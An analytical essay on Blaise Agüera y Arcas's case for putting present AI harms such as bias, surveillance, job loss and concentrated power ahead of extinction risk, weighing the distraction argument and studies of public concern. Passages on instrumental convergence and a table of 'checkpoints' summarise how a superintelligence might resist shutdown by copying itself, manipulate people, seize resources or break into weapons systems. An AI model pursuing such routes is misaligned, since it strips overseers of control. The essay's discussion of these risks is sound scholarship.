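# Blaise Agüera y Arcas on Putting Present AI Harms Before Extinction Risk

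## Who Agüera y Arcas is and which AI harms he puts first

Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president and fellow at Google who thinks governments and researchers should deal with the damage AI does now before they worry about AI killing everyone. In this debate, existential risk narrowly means the risk that AI causes human extinction, though some writers also include a permanent collapse of civilization or humanity losing control of its future. Agüera y Arcas considers extinction by a rogue AI, one that pursues its own goals outside human control, very unlikely. He puts more weight on present harms such as biased decisions, surveillance, manipulation, lost jobs and the concentration of power. Many people share that view, but few of them also think, as he does, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of cognitive tasks, already exists.

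His background is in physics and computational neuroscience. Microsoft bought his start-up and made him a distinguished engineer, and in 2013 he moved to Google. He describes his work since then in Nikkei Business' *宇宙に太陽光発電＋データセンター 未来のAI社会を見据えパラダイム変革*, a Japanese interview that Google sponsored. He started at Google as a research group of one, which grew to about 600 people. While most of the field worked on large models, the group built small ones that run on Android and Pixel phones, and developed ways to train models without collecting users' private data. A few years ago he became chief technology officer of Technology & Society, a unit that studies how to bring AI into use safely and ethically. He also founded Paradigms of Intelligence, a basic-research team that studies subjects from chips to the social structures around AI.

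### The dispute of 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, signed it. Ibrahim later told Fortune (2026) that the odds of extinction are "not zero" and that anything more exact would be a guess.

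The replies started the same day. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) answered that, judging by past technologies, the people who control a technology are a greater danger than the technology itself. By October there were enough factions that Schneier on Security (2023), security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, published a guide to telling them apart by vocabulary. One group talks about safety, another about ethics or integrity, and others about security or economics. The guide called the extinction camp the loudest.

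"AI safety" researchers, as the term was used in 2023, worry about powerful systems that people cannot control. "AI ethics" researchers study what existing systems do to people, especially people with little power. Agüera y Arcas joined the argument that year with *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written with three Montreal academics, Blake Richards of McGill University and Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar of the Université de Montréal. They pointed out that the leaders of AI ethics had signed neither the extinction statement nor an earlier Future of Life Institute letter calling for a pause on experiments with giant models. The four found the split between the camps odd, since both want to reduce AI's risks. They also thought it left out people who belong to neither camp, and gave indigenous perspectives as their example.

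The four stood close to the ethics camp on priorities but disagreed with it about what AI can do. They complained that many in AI ethics "appear to broadly critique or dismiss progress in AI generally". Agüera y Arcas has since gone much further on his own. The foundation Long Now published an essay below the notice of a talk he gave there in September 2025, complaining that many European and American intellectuals call AI fake and put words like "understanding" in quotation marks. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, the online text of the last chapter of *What Is Intelligence?*, he criticizes both sides. "AI doomers", in his terms, fear that superintelligent machines will enslave or exterminate us, while "AI deniers" hold that a computer cannot have agency by definition. He thinks both wrongly see the world as a contest over who dominates whom.

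Critics who see language models as glorified autocomplete have an easy reason not to fear extinction from AI. Agüera y Arcas doesn't see them that way, so he needs a different reason.

As a Google executive, Agüera y Arcas has an obvious interest in which AI risks regulators pursue. But working for Google does not by itself determine which side a person takes. Ibrahim also works there and told Fortune that it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk.

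### What he has said, and when

The earliest statement that bears on the question predates ChatGPT. In January 2022 he discussed nuclear weapons, climate, biased algorithms and privacy in Carnegie Council's *AI, Movable Type, & Federated Learning, avec Blaise Aguera y Arcas* (2022), an English-language podcast despite the French in its title. The essay with Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar followed in 2023, in the magazine *Noema*. In October of that year *Noema* also ran "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", which he wrote with the computer scientist Peter Norvig. Metacast's *Are Our Tools Becoming Part of Us?* (2024), the page of a podcast he recorded the next spring, lists that essay beside another book of his from 2023, *Who Are We Now?*

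Most of his recent writing is about what intelligence is. Noema's author page, *Blaise Agüera y Arcas*, lists an essay on that subject from April 2025 and one on Hindu thought, computer science and quantum physics from September 2025, the month *What Is Intelligence?* came out. On December 1, 2025, the *Los Angeles Review of Books* published his conversation with the attorney and editor Julien Crockett. In March 2026 he gave an interview to the Poggio Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before a talk there. The same month, in Metacast's *The Next Leap for Intelligence* (2026), he repeated that general intelligence has arrived and was optimistic about where it leads. Long Now's *Baratunde Thurston & Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2026) announced an October event on the idea that life tends to thrive through cooperation rather than dominance.

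Only the 2023 essay with the three Montreal researchers is entirely about extinction, but he still stands by it. He cites it in the book when he ranks a hostile superintelligence well below nuclear war and climate change.

### Bias and surveillance

Bias is the present harm on which he has the longest record. In 2017 he wrote "Physiognomy's New Clothes" with the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell and the psychologist Alexander Todorov. It criticized a Chinese paper's claim that a neural network could tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces with about 90 percent accuracy. Speaking to Carnegie Council five years later, he objected to what that figure measured but did not dispute the figure itself. Courts decide who counts as a criminal, so if they are biased, a network that learns to match their verdicts learns the bias. He said even a crude race detector would score well on such a test,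 and he was sure the same method would work in the United States too. Using the system makes the problem worse, because its judgments feed back into the records that made it look accurate.

He criticized a Stanford study in the same way. Stanford researchers had reported that software could tell from a photograph whether a person was gay or straight. The pictures came from dating and social media profiles, and Agüera y Arcas says camera angle "seems to have been the main effect." Straight women tended to photograph themselves from above, straight men from below, and gay men and lesbians from straight ahead, which he explains by the expected height of the partner. His general point holds even if that explanation is wrong. In his experience, researchers watch their accuracy figures closely but often miss what the figures mean once a system is used in society.

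He has built a privacy technology, federated learning, which sends a model to people's phones. Each phone improves the model on its own data and returns only the changes, so the data never has to reach a central server. A companion method, secure aggregation, encrypts those changes so that whoever runs the servers cannot reconstruct anyone's data from them.

Agüera y Arcas called federated learning "probably the most important thing that my team has done" at Google. He compares it to surgeons who meet once a year to trade what they have learned without discussing any patient by name. By 2022, health care had become one of its biggest uses, since privacy law limits how hospitals can pool records.

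Federated learning protects people from the company that trains the model. It does little about street cameras or employers who log every keystroke, the cases he and his co-authors worry about in print. Richards and colleagues gave the example of facial recognition that tracks individuals and limits their basic freedoms. In the 2025 book he warns that AI gives unscrupulous employers the means to watch and control workers in "cruel, unprecedented ways", and adds that some governments already do much the same to their citizens on a massive scale. He names no country and gives no figures. He argues that societies should forbid such uses, as they came to forbid child labor in factories.

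### Power and jobs

Concentration of power is the harm he has changed his mind about most. In 2022 he told Carnegie Council that AI was "massively democratized", since companies published their results at once and anyone could build on them. He worried most about advanced technology putting more capability into more hands. He thought Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook, Google and Baidu led the field because they held the data, but he expected that advantage to fade as models moved onto people's own devices. A year later he and his three co-authors listed "the concentration of wealth and power" among the real risks of AI.

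His current work suggests why the advantage might last. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a research project he leads on putting solar-powered data centers in orbit. He told Nikkei Business that he wasn't worried about AI's electricity use at first, because he expected the energy needed for computation to fall at least a thousandfold within several years. He then realized that cheaper AI would be used more, perhaps enough to cancel out the savings and exceed the power supply. Very few organizations could pursue a solution that needs hundreds or thousands of satellites, and Google, his employer, is one of them. Suncatcher would therefore tend to centralize computing, whereas federated learning spreads training over millions of phones.

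He covers jobs in the most detail, in the "Economics" section of the book's last chapter. He starts with the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. He writes that they did not oppose technology, and had helped develop some of it, but wanted to keep their livelihoods while the work changed. They lost because no regulation stopped factory owners from shedding workers as fast as possible. Over the long run, technology has created far more livelihoods than it destroyed, and he cites early data in which AI most helped workers with gaps in skill or language.

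He then doubts his own comparison, because earlier machines were tools, while AI systems are becoming agents that could do any kind of information work and, with robot bodies, much physical work. He expects AI to become able to do every high-status desk job. He suspects the safest jobs will be those where people want a human present, such as the barista jobs at the cafe where he wrote most of the book.

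Agüera y Arcas illustrates the worst case with a thought experiment from the futurist Martin Ford. Aliens land on Earth wanting only to be useful. They learn any skill, work for nothing and multiply within months. Firms make fortunes by using them, and those that refuse go under. But the aliens buy nothing and the people they replaced can afford very little, so the firms run out of customers and the economy collapses. Agüera y Arcas is unsettled that the aliens do exactly as they are told, because it means perfectly obedient AI could produce the same result. Ford proposes a basic income for everybody. Agüera y Arcas is sympathetic, but admits that nobody knows how markets would work among AI producers that consume nothing. He thinks social and institutional friction will at least delay this outcome.

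The evidence from 2026 looks more like a harder start for young workers than a collapse in employment. Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs that AI hardly touches, so something besides AI must explain part of the decline. Where AI does seem to have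 an effect, it falls on people looking for a first job. That fits poorly with the hopeful early data, in which the least skilled gained the most, though a tool can help beginners who have a job and still give employers a reason to hire fewer of them.

### Have his priorities stayed the same?

Set side by side, his lists from four years do not quite match.

| Date and source | Dangers he ranks above rogue AI | AI-related harms he names |
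|---|---|---|
| January 2022, Carnegie Council | Climate collapse, "probably the biggest"; nuclear weapons | Disinformation, unhealthy social networks, biased face-reading, automation of office work |
| 2023, Richards and colleagues (four authors) | Climate change, nuclear war, pandemics | Manipulation of people by people ("perhaps foremost"), surveillance, automation, concentrated wealth and power, bias, badly designed systems in critical roles |
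| 2025, the book, Antikythera | Nuclear war, climate change | Disinformation, surveillance, a possible clash between AI and capitalism |
| December 2025, interview with Crockett | Nuclear weapons, climate change | Disruption of politics, the economy and social media |

Agüera y Arcas's view of existential threats has hardly changed. In 2022 he said that AI was not among the top several, and in *Is There Anything "Artificial" About Artificial Intelligence?* he told Crockett (2025) that nuclear weapons and climate change are the "truly dangerous" things.

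The harms in the right-hand column change over time. In 2023 the worst case was a person using AI to deceive other people. By the end of 2025 he was asking whether politics as we practice it still makes sense, whether the economic system can still work, and whether human brains are suited to social media at all. Bias, the subject he made his name on as a critic, is missing from both of the 2025 lists. Some of this change may be due to authorship, since four people agreed on the 2023 wording and he alone is responsible for the rest. His worry about social media also predates 2025. In 2022 he described a massacre that grew out of ordinary WhatsApp messages, with no ranking algorithm involved. Still, his attention has moved from what people do with particular systems to whether existing institutions can cope with AI in general, which is much harder to regulate.

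The label "present harms first" also obscures the fact that the two dangers he ranks highest are not AI harms, and that he ranks them there because they could end civilization or the species. He is willing to put extinction first when he finds the threat credible. He disagrees with the signers of the 2023 statement about whether rogue AI is such a threat, so his position depends a good deal on how likely he thinks it is.

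## Does attention to extinction take attention from present harms?

Richards and colleagues think that talk of extinction by AI does harm of its own, because it draws attention and money away from the damage AI already does. People call this the distraction argument. Some critics who make it suspect AI companies of hyping their products, but the four assume that most people who raise the alarm are sincere and have overlooked a side effect. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

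1. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, funders have limited money, and researchers and the public can attend to only so many problems at once.
2. Calling extinction by AI a "global priority" ranks it among society's most important problems, which pulls laws, money and attention toward it.
3. Researchers have documented AI's present harms and proposed remedies, whereas extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely and hard to plan for.
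4. So extinction by AI should not rank with pandemics and nuclear war, as the Center for AI Safety's statement asked.

Agüera y Arcas and his three co-authors argue that public attention concentrates on a few subjects because people take cues from each other about what to worry about. This is their answer to the obvious objection that everything on the list could be a priority.

The four don't want research on extinction to stop. They expect some of it to be useful soon, such as work on giving AI systems a sense of ethics or on detecting manipulative behavior that no engineer intended. They also acknowledge that fear of rogue AI gets policymakers to look at AI safety, though they worry that such an emotive subject could backfire.

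### Pascal's wager

The four compare the idea of preparing for extinction just in case to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, since the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is eternal. A common way to compare risks is to multiply how bad an outcome is by how likely it is. If the outcome is infinitely bad, any probability above zero gives an infinite result, so even a remote risk outranks everything else. The four say that someone who reasoned this way about AI would want to stop all AI research, or even bomb data centers. Most AI researchers want neither, so the four suspect that these researchers, at some level, consider extinction remote.

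That inference is weak, because a researcher can take the risk seriously and still think that bombing data centers would make things worse. Extinction is also a finite harm if we measure it by the number of people it would kill, which is about 8 billion today. A 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction means 8 million expected deaths, and a 1 in a million chance means 8,000, far fewer than die on the roads each year.

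The objection works against anyone who relies on infinite stakes, but it doesn't settle a case where the stakes are finite and the probability isn't tiny. The signers of the 2023 statement put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, whereas infinite stakes would have put it far above both. Agüera y Arcas and his three co-authors agree that probability should count, but their essay calls extinction by rogue AI "extremely unlikely" without giving a figure.

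Expected deaths also don't show how many deaths a given amount of money could prevent. Suppose a research program could cut the risk of extinction by one percent of its current level. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, the program would save 80,000 lives in expectation, and if it were 1 in a million, 80. A program to fix faulty medical software might well save more than 80, and the problem it addresses is known to exist. The position of the four is strongest here, because present harms often have a known remedy. For people who also count future generations, so many more lives are at stake that even very small probabilities of extinction matter again.

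### The asteroid comparison

The four also point out that a large asteroid could wipe out humanity, yet "relatively little money and time" goes into preventing it. Society has decided to concentrate on likelier problems such as climate change, and they think it should treat rogue AI as it treats asteroids.

Spending on asteroid defense has grown a lot. NASA's planetary defense program cost about $4 million a year in the early 2000s and later reached about $200 million, according to The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep*. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) lists $296.7 million for 2024 and a request of $304.2 million for 2026. Most of that pays for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for dangerous asteroids. Congress gave the telescope $300 million for 2026, more than the White House had requested, according to *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly,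 2026). A congressional committee has proposed another $283.7 million for 2027, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026).

That is only a little over one percent of NASA's budget, and the program has struggled. In 2005 Congress set NASA the goal of finding 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters wide by 2020. By April 2025 it had found about 45 percent, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The office in charge had one full-time civil servant. Under NASA's budget plan, planetary defense funding drops to $81 million in 2028, once most of the spending on the telescope is over. "Relatively little" is a fair description, though governments are clearly not ignoring the problem.

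The comparison is also less helpful to the four because astronomers have observations to support calling a strike unlikely. They once ranked Apophis, an asteroid 370 meters wide, among the most hazardous known, but later ruled out an impact for the next 100 years. In January 2025, the estimated chance that another asteroid, 2024 YR4, would hit Earth in 2032 passed 1 percent, the level at which NASA has to alert the rest of the government. More observations in February cut the chance to almost zero. These observations required telescopes that somebody had to pay for. Nobody can measure the odds of a rogue AI in the same way, so the case for calling it unlikely rests on argument. That could be a reason to spend more on studying the risk, even for someone who expects the answer to be reassuring.

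### Does the distraction run only one way?

Richards and colleagues also say that putting extinction first may hurt work on known harms, and that "the converse is not true". Limited attention alone can't establish this asymmetry, because an afternoon that a legislator spends on facial recognition is also unavailable for work on rogue AI.

Planetary defense is an awkward example for them here too, because in that case ordinary science crowded out protection against a rare catastrophe. According to the audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General, a 2023 draft assessment that NASA never released found that asteroid missions had lost out on funding to high-profile projects such as the Perseverance rover on Mars.

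The four need a further premise to make the effect run one way, that work on present harms also lowers the risk of extinction. Their best example is manipulation, since a superintelligent AI might persuade people to build power plants or deploy weapons for it. They propose teaching people about AI and building tools against the manipulation that scammers already attempt with it, much as companies train staff to spot phishing emails. They think trying to predict a superintelligence's tactics gives regulators nothing concrete to do. They also want people to oppose autonomous weapons of mass destruction, which would be dangerous with or without superintelligence.

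These examples are plausible, but they aren't evidence that the effect is large. Training that helps people notice a scam may not help against something far more persuasive than any scammer. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) offers a different kind of support, arguing that the damage AI does to society now could make other threats to humanity worse, so reducing that damage would also reduce those threats. However, it is a position paper and leaves it to later work to estimate how much this matters.

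The four's position also contains a tension. They expect some research on extinction to help with manipulation today, so each kind of work can benefit the other. More overlap between the two strengthens the case that fixing present harms protects against extinction, but it also means that attention to extinction takes less away from work on present harms.

### What happens to public concern

Researchers can test whether extinction talk distracts people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. All the participants were in the United States except 1,500 British people in the second experiment. One group read five headlines, with their opening passages, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits,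 and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content would differ.

Participants then rated outcomes such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing each one. They realized that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how much it would matter, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the second experiment, and asked all three questions in the third.

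The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was much less clear. In the table, a low adjusted P-value means that chance is an unlikely explanation, after a correction for the study's many tests.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P-value |
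|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the drop in perceived impact in the second experiment looks like distraction. That drop just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. In the first experiment, concern about immediate harms went up. The paper's title is a bit stronger than these results support. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that talk about distant dangers does not "automatically" crowd out awareness of current ones.

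The design also limits how well the experiments test the four's argument. Participants could give every harm a nine on the rating scale, so they didn't have to choose between harms the way a legislature has to choose between bills. The first two experiments also had people rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but the published test of distraction uses the ratings. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the study as showing that the distraction claim is false, but the data don't establish that.

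Talk of extinction may not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, argue that it has failed to mobilize the public for long, and that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, people who want stricter AI rules have a tactical reason to talk about present harms, whatever they think of the odds of extinction.

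### Laws, budgets and research agendas

The four worry mainly about institutions, where there is less evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple version of the claim that attention to extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the opposing view that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms.

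*Big bang, low bar* reports that the White House and 10 Downing Street were discussing extinction risk in 2023, even before that November's AI Safety Summit in Britain. But Britain's House of Lords called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

The fullest assessment comes from Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter. They break the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that extinction talk has four effects, and they dispute each of them:

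- **More hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the money and the fear.
- **Tech executives dominate policy debates.** Executives are prominent, but they already had power and resources. In tobacco and energy they used that position to play risks down.
- **Companies steer the debate toward the future.** Companies also respond to present harms that hurt their brands. Google's chief executive called historically inaccurate and biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline.
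- **Politicians legislate for future AI.** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement.

The second premise is that these effects, if real, would distract from present harms. They reply that attention and resources "are not always zero-sum", and that interest in AI ethics and funding for ethics organizations have held steady or grown. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but concede that some distraction is possible. For instance, someone worried about present harms might prioritize removing biased material from training data, which might look useless to someone worried about extinction.

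This answers other critics better than it answers Richards and colleagues. Swoboda and colleagues build their version of the argument mostly from a *Nature* editorial and from critics who suspect companies and politicians of using extinction as cover. Richards and colleagues argue from limited laws, money and attention, which doesn't require that suspicion. Saying that attention isn't always zero-sum leaves open how often it is. The examples from California and Washington make it hard to believe that concern about extinction has pushed present harms off the agenda, but they can't show how many more laws on bias or surveillance there would have been without that concern.

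### Is it a false choice?

Brauner and Chan (2023), who helped write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, reject the choice between addressing present harms and addressing extinction risk. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, they argue that both kinds of harm have common causes. One is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. They describe a health care algorithm that was supposed to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending as a stand-in for need, and since less money had been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them. They fear the same kind of mistake in a far more powerful system.

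Another cause is pressure to deploy AI quickly with little accountability. Brauner and Chan propose measures they think would help with both problems: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits of AI laboratories, human control over critical decisions, and more funding for safety and research on social impacts. Audits are the most convincing example, since they have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and auditors could also look for signs that a system is escaping human control. Brauner and Chan admit that the two kinds of work sometimes differ, so some competition for resources remains even if they are right about the causes.

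Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives the strongest recent restatement of the case for putting present harms first. It welcomes the move away from existential risk at that year's AI summit in Paris and says that, as research money gets scarcer, policymakers and researchers should give "the bulk of their time and energy" to more urgent problems. It still takes existential risk seriously and supports continued research on alignment (making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people want), partly because fixing today's failures may offer clues to later ones. Its argument doesn't depend on the claim that extinction talk has already done measurable damage.

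But the Brookings argument depends on there being plenty of time. Its premises are that general intelligence is remote and that there is no evidence AI agents are close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. That assessment has dated quickly, since AI now writes a substantial share of the code at the leading AI companies, though people still direct the work.

Brookings says that protective measures will become necessary as AI approaches general intelligence. Agüera y Arcas could not have used this to defend putting extinction risk second, even in 2025, because he thinks general AI has already arrived. By Brookings' standard, he should give extinction risk higher priority unless he has some other reason to think extinction is unlikely.

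## Can extinction be unlikely if general AI already exists?

Agüera y Arcas thinks general AI arrived gradually and with little fanfare, which is part of why it doesn't alarm him. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), he and Norvig compared that year's chatbots with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now known as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC already had the key property, generality.

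Earlier AI systems were narrow. IBM's Deep Blue only played chess, and MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, only dealt with bacterial infections. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that language models are general in their topics, tasks, languages and media (text, images, sound). They considered it especially important that a model will also attempt any new task a user can describe in the prompt, without further training. For example, a user can define "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and ask for some. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models invented citations and got simple sums wrong, but said that fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence, which is a different project.

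Agüera y Arcas had not expected next-word prediction to lead to general intelligence. He told the Poggio Lab that in 2015, when his team was using it for phone keyboards, he knew nobody who did. He changed his mind in 2021 after late-night conversations with LaMDA, an early Google language model that could explain a joke or write a short program it had never seen. He called current models "jagged", meaning very good at some things people do badly and bad at some things most people do well, and added that people are jagged too.

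The psychologist Gary Marcus immediately disagreed in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), placing the essay in a long line of premature announcements. More recently, four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AGI has arrived, as Johnson reports for the university. Whether it has arrived depends largely on the definition. Agüera y Arcas says that models still lack a proper long-term memory, so someone whose definition requires one will date AGI later.

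Whether current AI is called general matters less for extinction risk than what Agüera y Arcas infers from the label. In the book he calls arguments over the exact date of AGI "bordering on absurd", because he sees continuous progress with no threshold to cross. But he also expects that progress to be dramatic, perhaps exponential, so the harmlessness of the first general systems is little evidence that later ones will be safe, and he needs other reasons to be calm about them.

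### Species don't form a ladder

Richards and colleagues argue that intelligence doesn't decide which species die out. They are responding to the fact that some people expect a superintelligence to drive humans to extinction, as humans have done to many less intelligent species. In the Late Devonian, plants spread quickly and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. One species wipes out another by competing for resources, overhunting it or ruining its environment, and they think none of these applies to current AI. In the book, Agüera y Arcas adds that dominance hierarchies stop animals of the same species from squabbling over food and mates. He sees no point in asking which dominates the other, the farmer or the wheat.

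The Devonian example also supports the case for worrying about extinction. The plants killed the animals without hostility, as a side effect, and many AI researchers fear that kind of side effect from AI.

Swoboda and colleagues lay out a version of the fear that doesn't depend on AI wanting to dominate anyone. It is hard to say precisely what we want, as King Midas discovered when his food turned to gold. Whatever an AI's goal is, the AI is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, gathers resources and prevents anyone from changing the goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. An AI with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist correction.

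Agüera y Arcas thinks this reasoning treats intelligence as maximizing a single quantity. If intelligence did work that way, he writes, the fear "would be justified". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard example is an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible, which turns the whole world into paperclips. Agüera y Arcas replies that nothing alive behaves like this. If a single score determined a person's choices, someone who prefers Y to X and Z to Y would have to prefer Z to X, since Z would have the highest score. In 1969 Amos Tversky showed that people sometimes break this rule. He described a car buyer who starts with a $2,089 model and adds power steering, a radio and power brakes, each of which seems cheap beside the price of the car. At $2,593 the buyer may decide that the basic model was better, which completes a loop of preferences that no single score can produce.

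This argument works well against the paperclip story but less well against Swoboda and colleagues. People have circular preferences and have still wiped out other species. An agent only has to pursue something persistently to find resources and continued operation useful.

### AI needs people, for now

The four also point out that people supply AI with its energy, raw materials, chips and networks. They expect a superintelligence to notice this and preserve us, since it would need us as much as we need the plants that produce oxygen. They therefore think mutualism, in which both sides benefit, is more likely than competition. Agüera y Arcas goes further in the book, saying that AI depends on people, wheat and cows even more than humans do.

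This argument reflects his view that living things evolve mainly by joining forces. He admits that only a minority of biologists agree. His own evidence includes an experiment at Google with thousands of short, random computer programs. The team repeatedly picked two at random, joined them end to end, ran the result and separated them again. After a few million rounds, programs that copied themselves appeared, even with random mutation switched off. But the experiment isn't very reassuring about AI. He told the Poggio Lab that life arises because it "transforms the matter around it into more life", which is uncomfortably close to how the paperclip machine turns matter into paperclips.

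The four wrote only that AI depends on us "for now". To do without us, it would need automated mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories, and they expected robotics to develop much more slowly than software. But the delay may not be long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI that can replace human researchers might compress decades of technological development into years or months.

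AI could also need human labor without needing human consent. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets and persuade people to do what it wants. Being useful doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Agüera y Arcas himself writes, in discussing farming, that nobody thinks battery chickens are big winners because there are so many of them. People in a similar position would not be extinct, but they would have lost control of their future.

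Human dependence on AI is also a risk. In the book, Agüera y Arcas imagines a nuclear weapon detonated in space whose electromagnetic pulse destroys most electronics in the continental United States. In 1924 this would not have been a catastrophe, since only half of American homes had electricity. He expects that today it would quickly cause mass death. If people come to rely on AI as much as they now rely on electronics, an AI failure could kill a great many of them, whether or not the AI could survive without us.

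### Would people notice, and would they stop?

A checkpoint is a visible step toward extinction at which people could notice and intervene. Examples from Richards and colleagues include a fully automated economy and autonomous weapons of mass destruction. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument with five checkpoints and doubt each of them to some degree.

| Checkpoint | How people could intervene | Reply |
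|---|---|---|
| Building a superintelligence | Don't build it | Developers may not recognize the danger, and competition discourages stopping |
| Control over AI's resources | Keep power, chips and money in human hands | It could earn money and manipulate people |
| A fully automated economy | Limit automation | It could exploit the economic systems that already exist |
| Access to weapons | Refuse it | It could break in |
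| Shutdown | Switch it off | It could make copies, or make shutdown too disruptive |

The last four replies assume a system that is already better than people at nearly everything, including persuasion and hacking. If abilities improve step by step, weaker systems should try some of these things first and fail, warning people. So the argument depends largely on what happens in the period before a superintelligence exists, which Swoboda and colleagues also consider the most promising time to act.

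One worry is that new abilities can appear without warning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, citing work by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, reply that many sudden jumps come from how researchers score the tests. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.99, the share of perfect answers goes from 3 percent to 33 percent to 95 percent. A test that gives credit for each digit shows steady progress, while one that counts only perfect answers shows a leap. This is a good reason to think that developers can see abilities coming if they measure well. But a break-in, like the whole answer, either succeeds or fails, so steady progress can still produce a sudden change in what a system can do.

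People must also be willing to stop. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues reasonably ask why laboratories would be more willing to pause when more money is at stake. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, once asked whether people wouldn't simply notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, although mainly because of malicious use.

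Agüera y Arcas has made one checkpoint harder to use, because nobody can follow the instruction "stop before AGI" if there is no principled line at which AI becomes general. The remaining checkpoints are physical, such as the construction of data centers, which the four said would remain under human control. His own project to put data centers in orbit would pass one of these physical checkpoints.

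### AI learned from human language

Agüera y Arcas told Crockett that Bostrom had wrongly imagined AI as an alien game player, like "a kind of superintelligent spider", whose strategies nobody could understand. General AI came instead from training on huge amounts of human language, and Agüera y Arcas finds even its logical mistakes surprisingly human. He doesn't conclude that AI is therefore aligned. People disagree about values, and he considers the idea of one correct alignment "antihuman".

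Agüera y Arcas is right that today's AI is easier to understand than the AI Bostrom imagined. But human writing is full of deceit and cruelty as well as kindness, and he says the systems are human "for good and for ill". Training also now involves more than language. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) discusses models that developers improve with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This brings back some of the score-chasing that worried Bostrom, and these models have also learned how people think.

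Disagreements about values also matter little here, because nearly everyone agrees that an AI should not break into a stranger's computers during a test.

### Many minds

Evans and colleagues think the old idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike power is "almost certainly wrong". They argue that intelligence has always grown through groups. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the troop, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member understood. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy.

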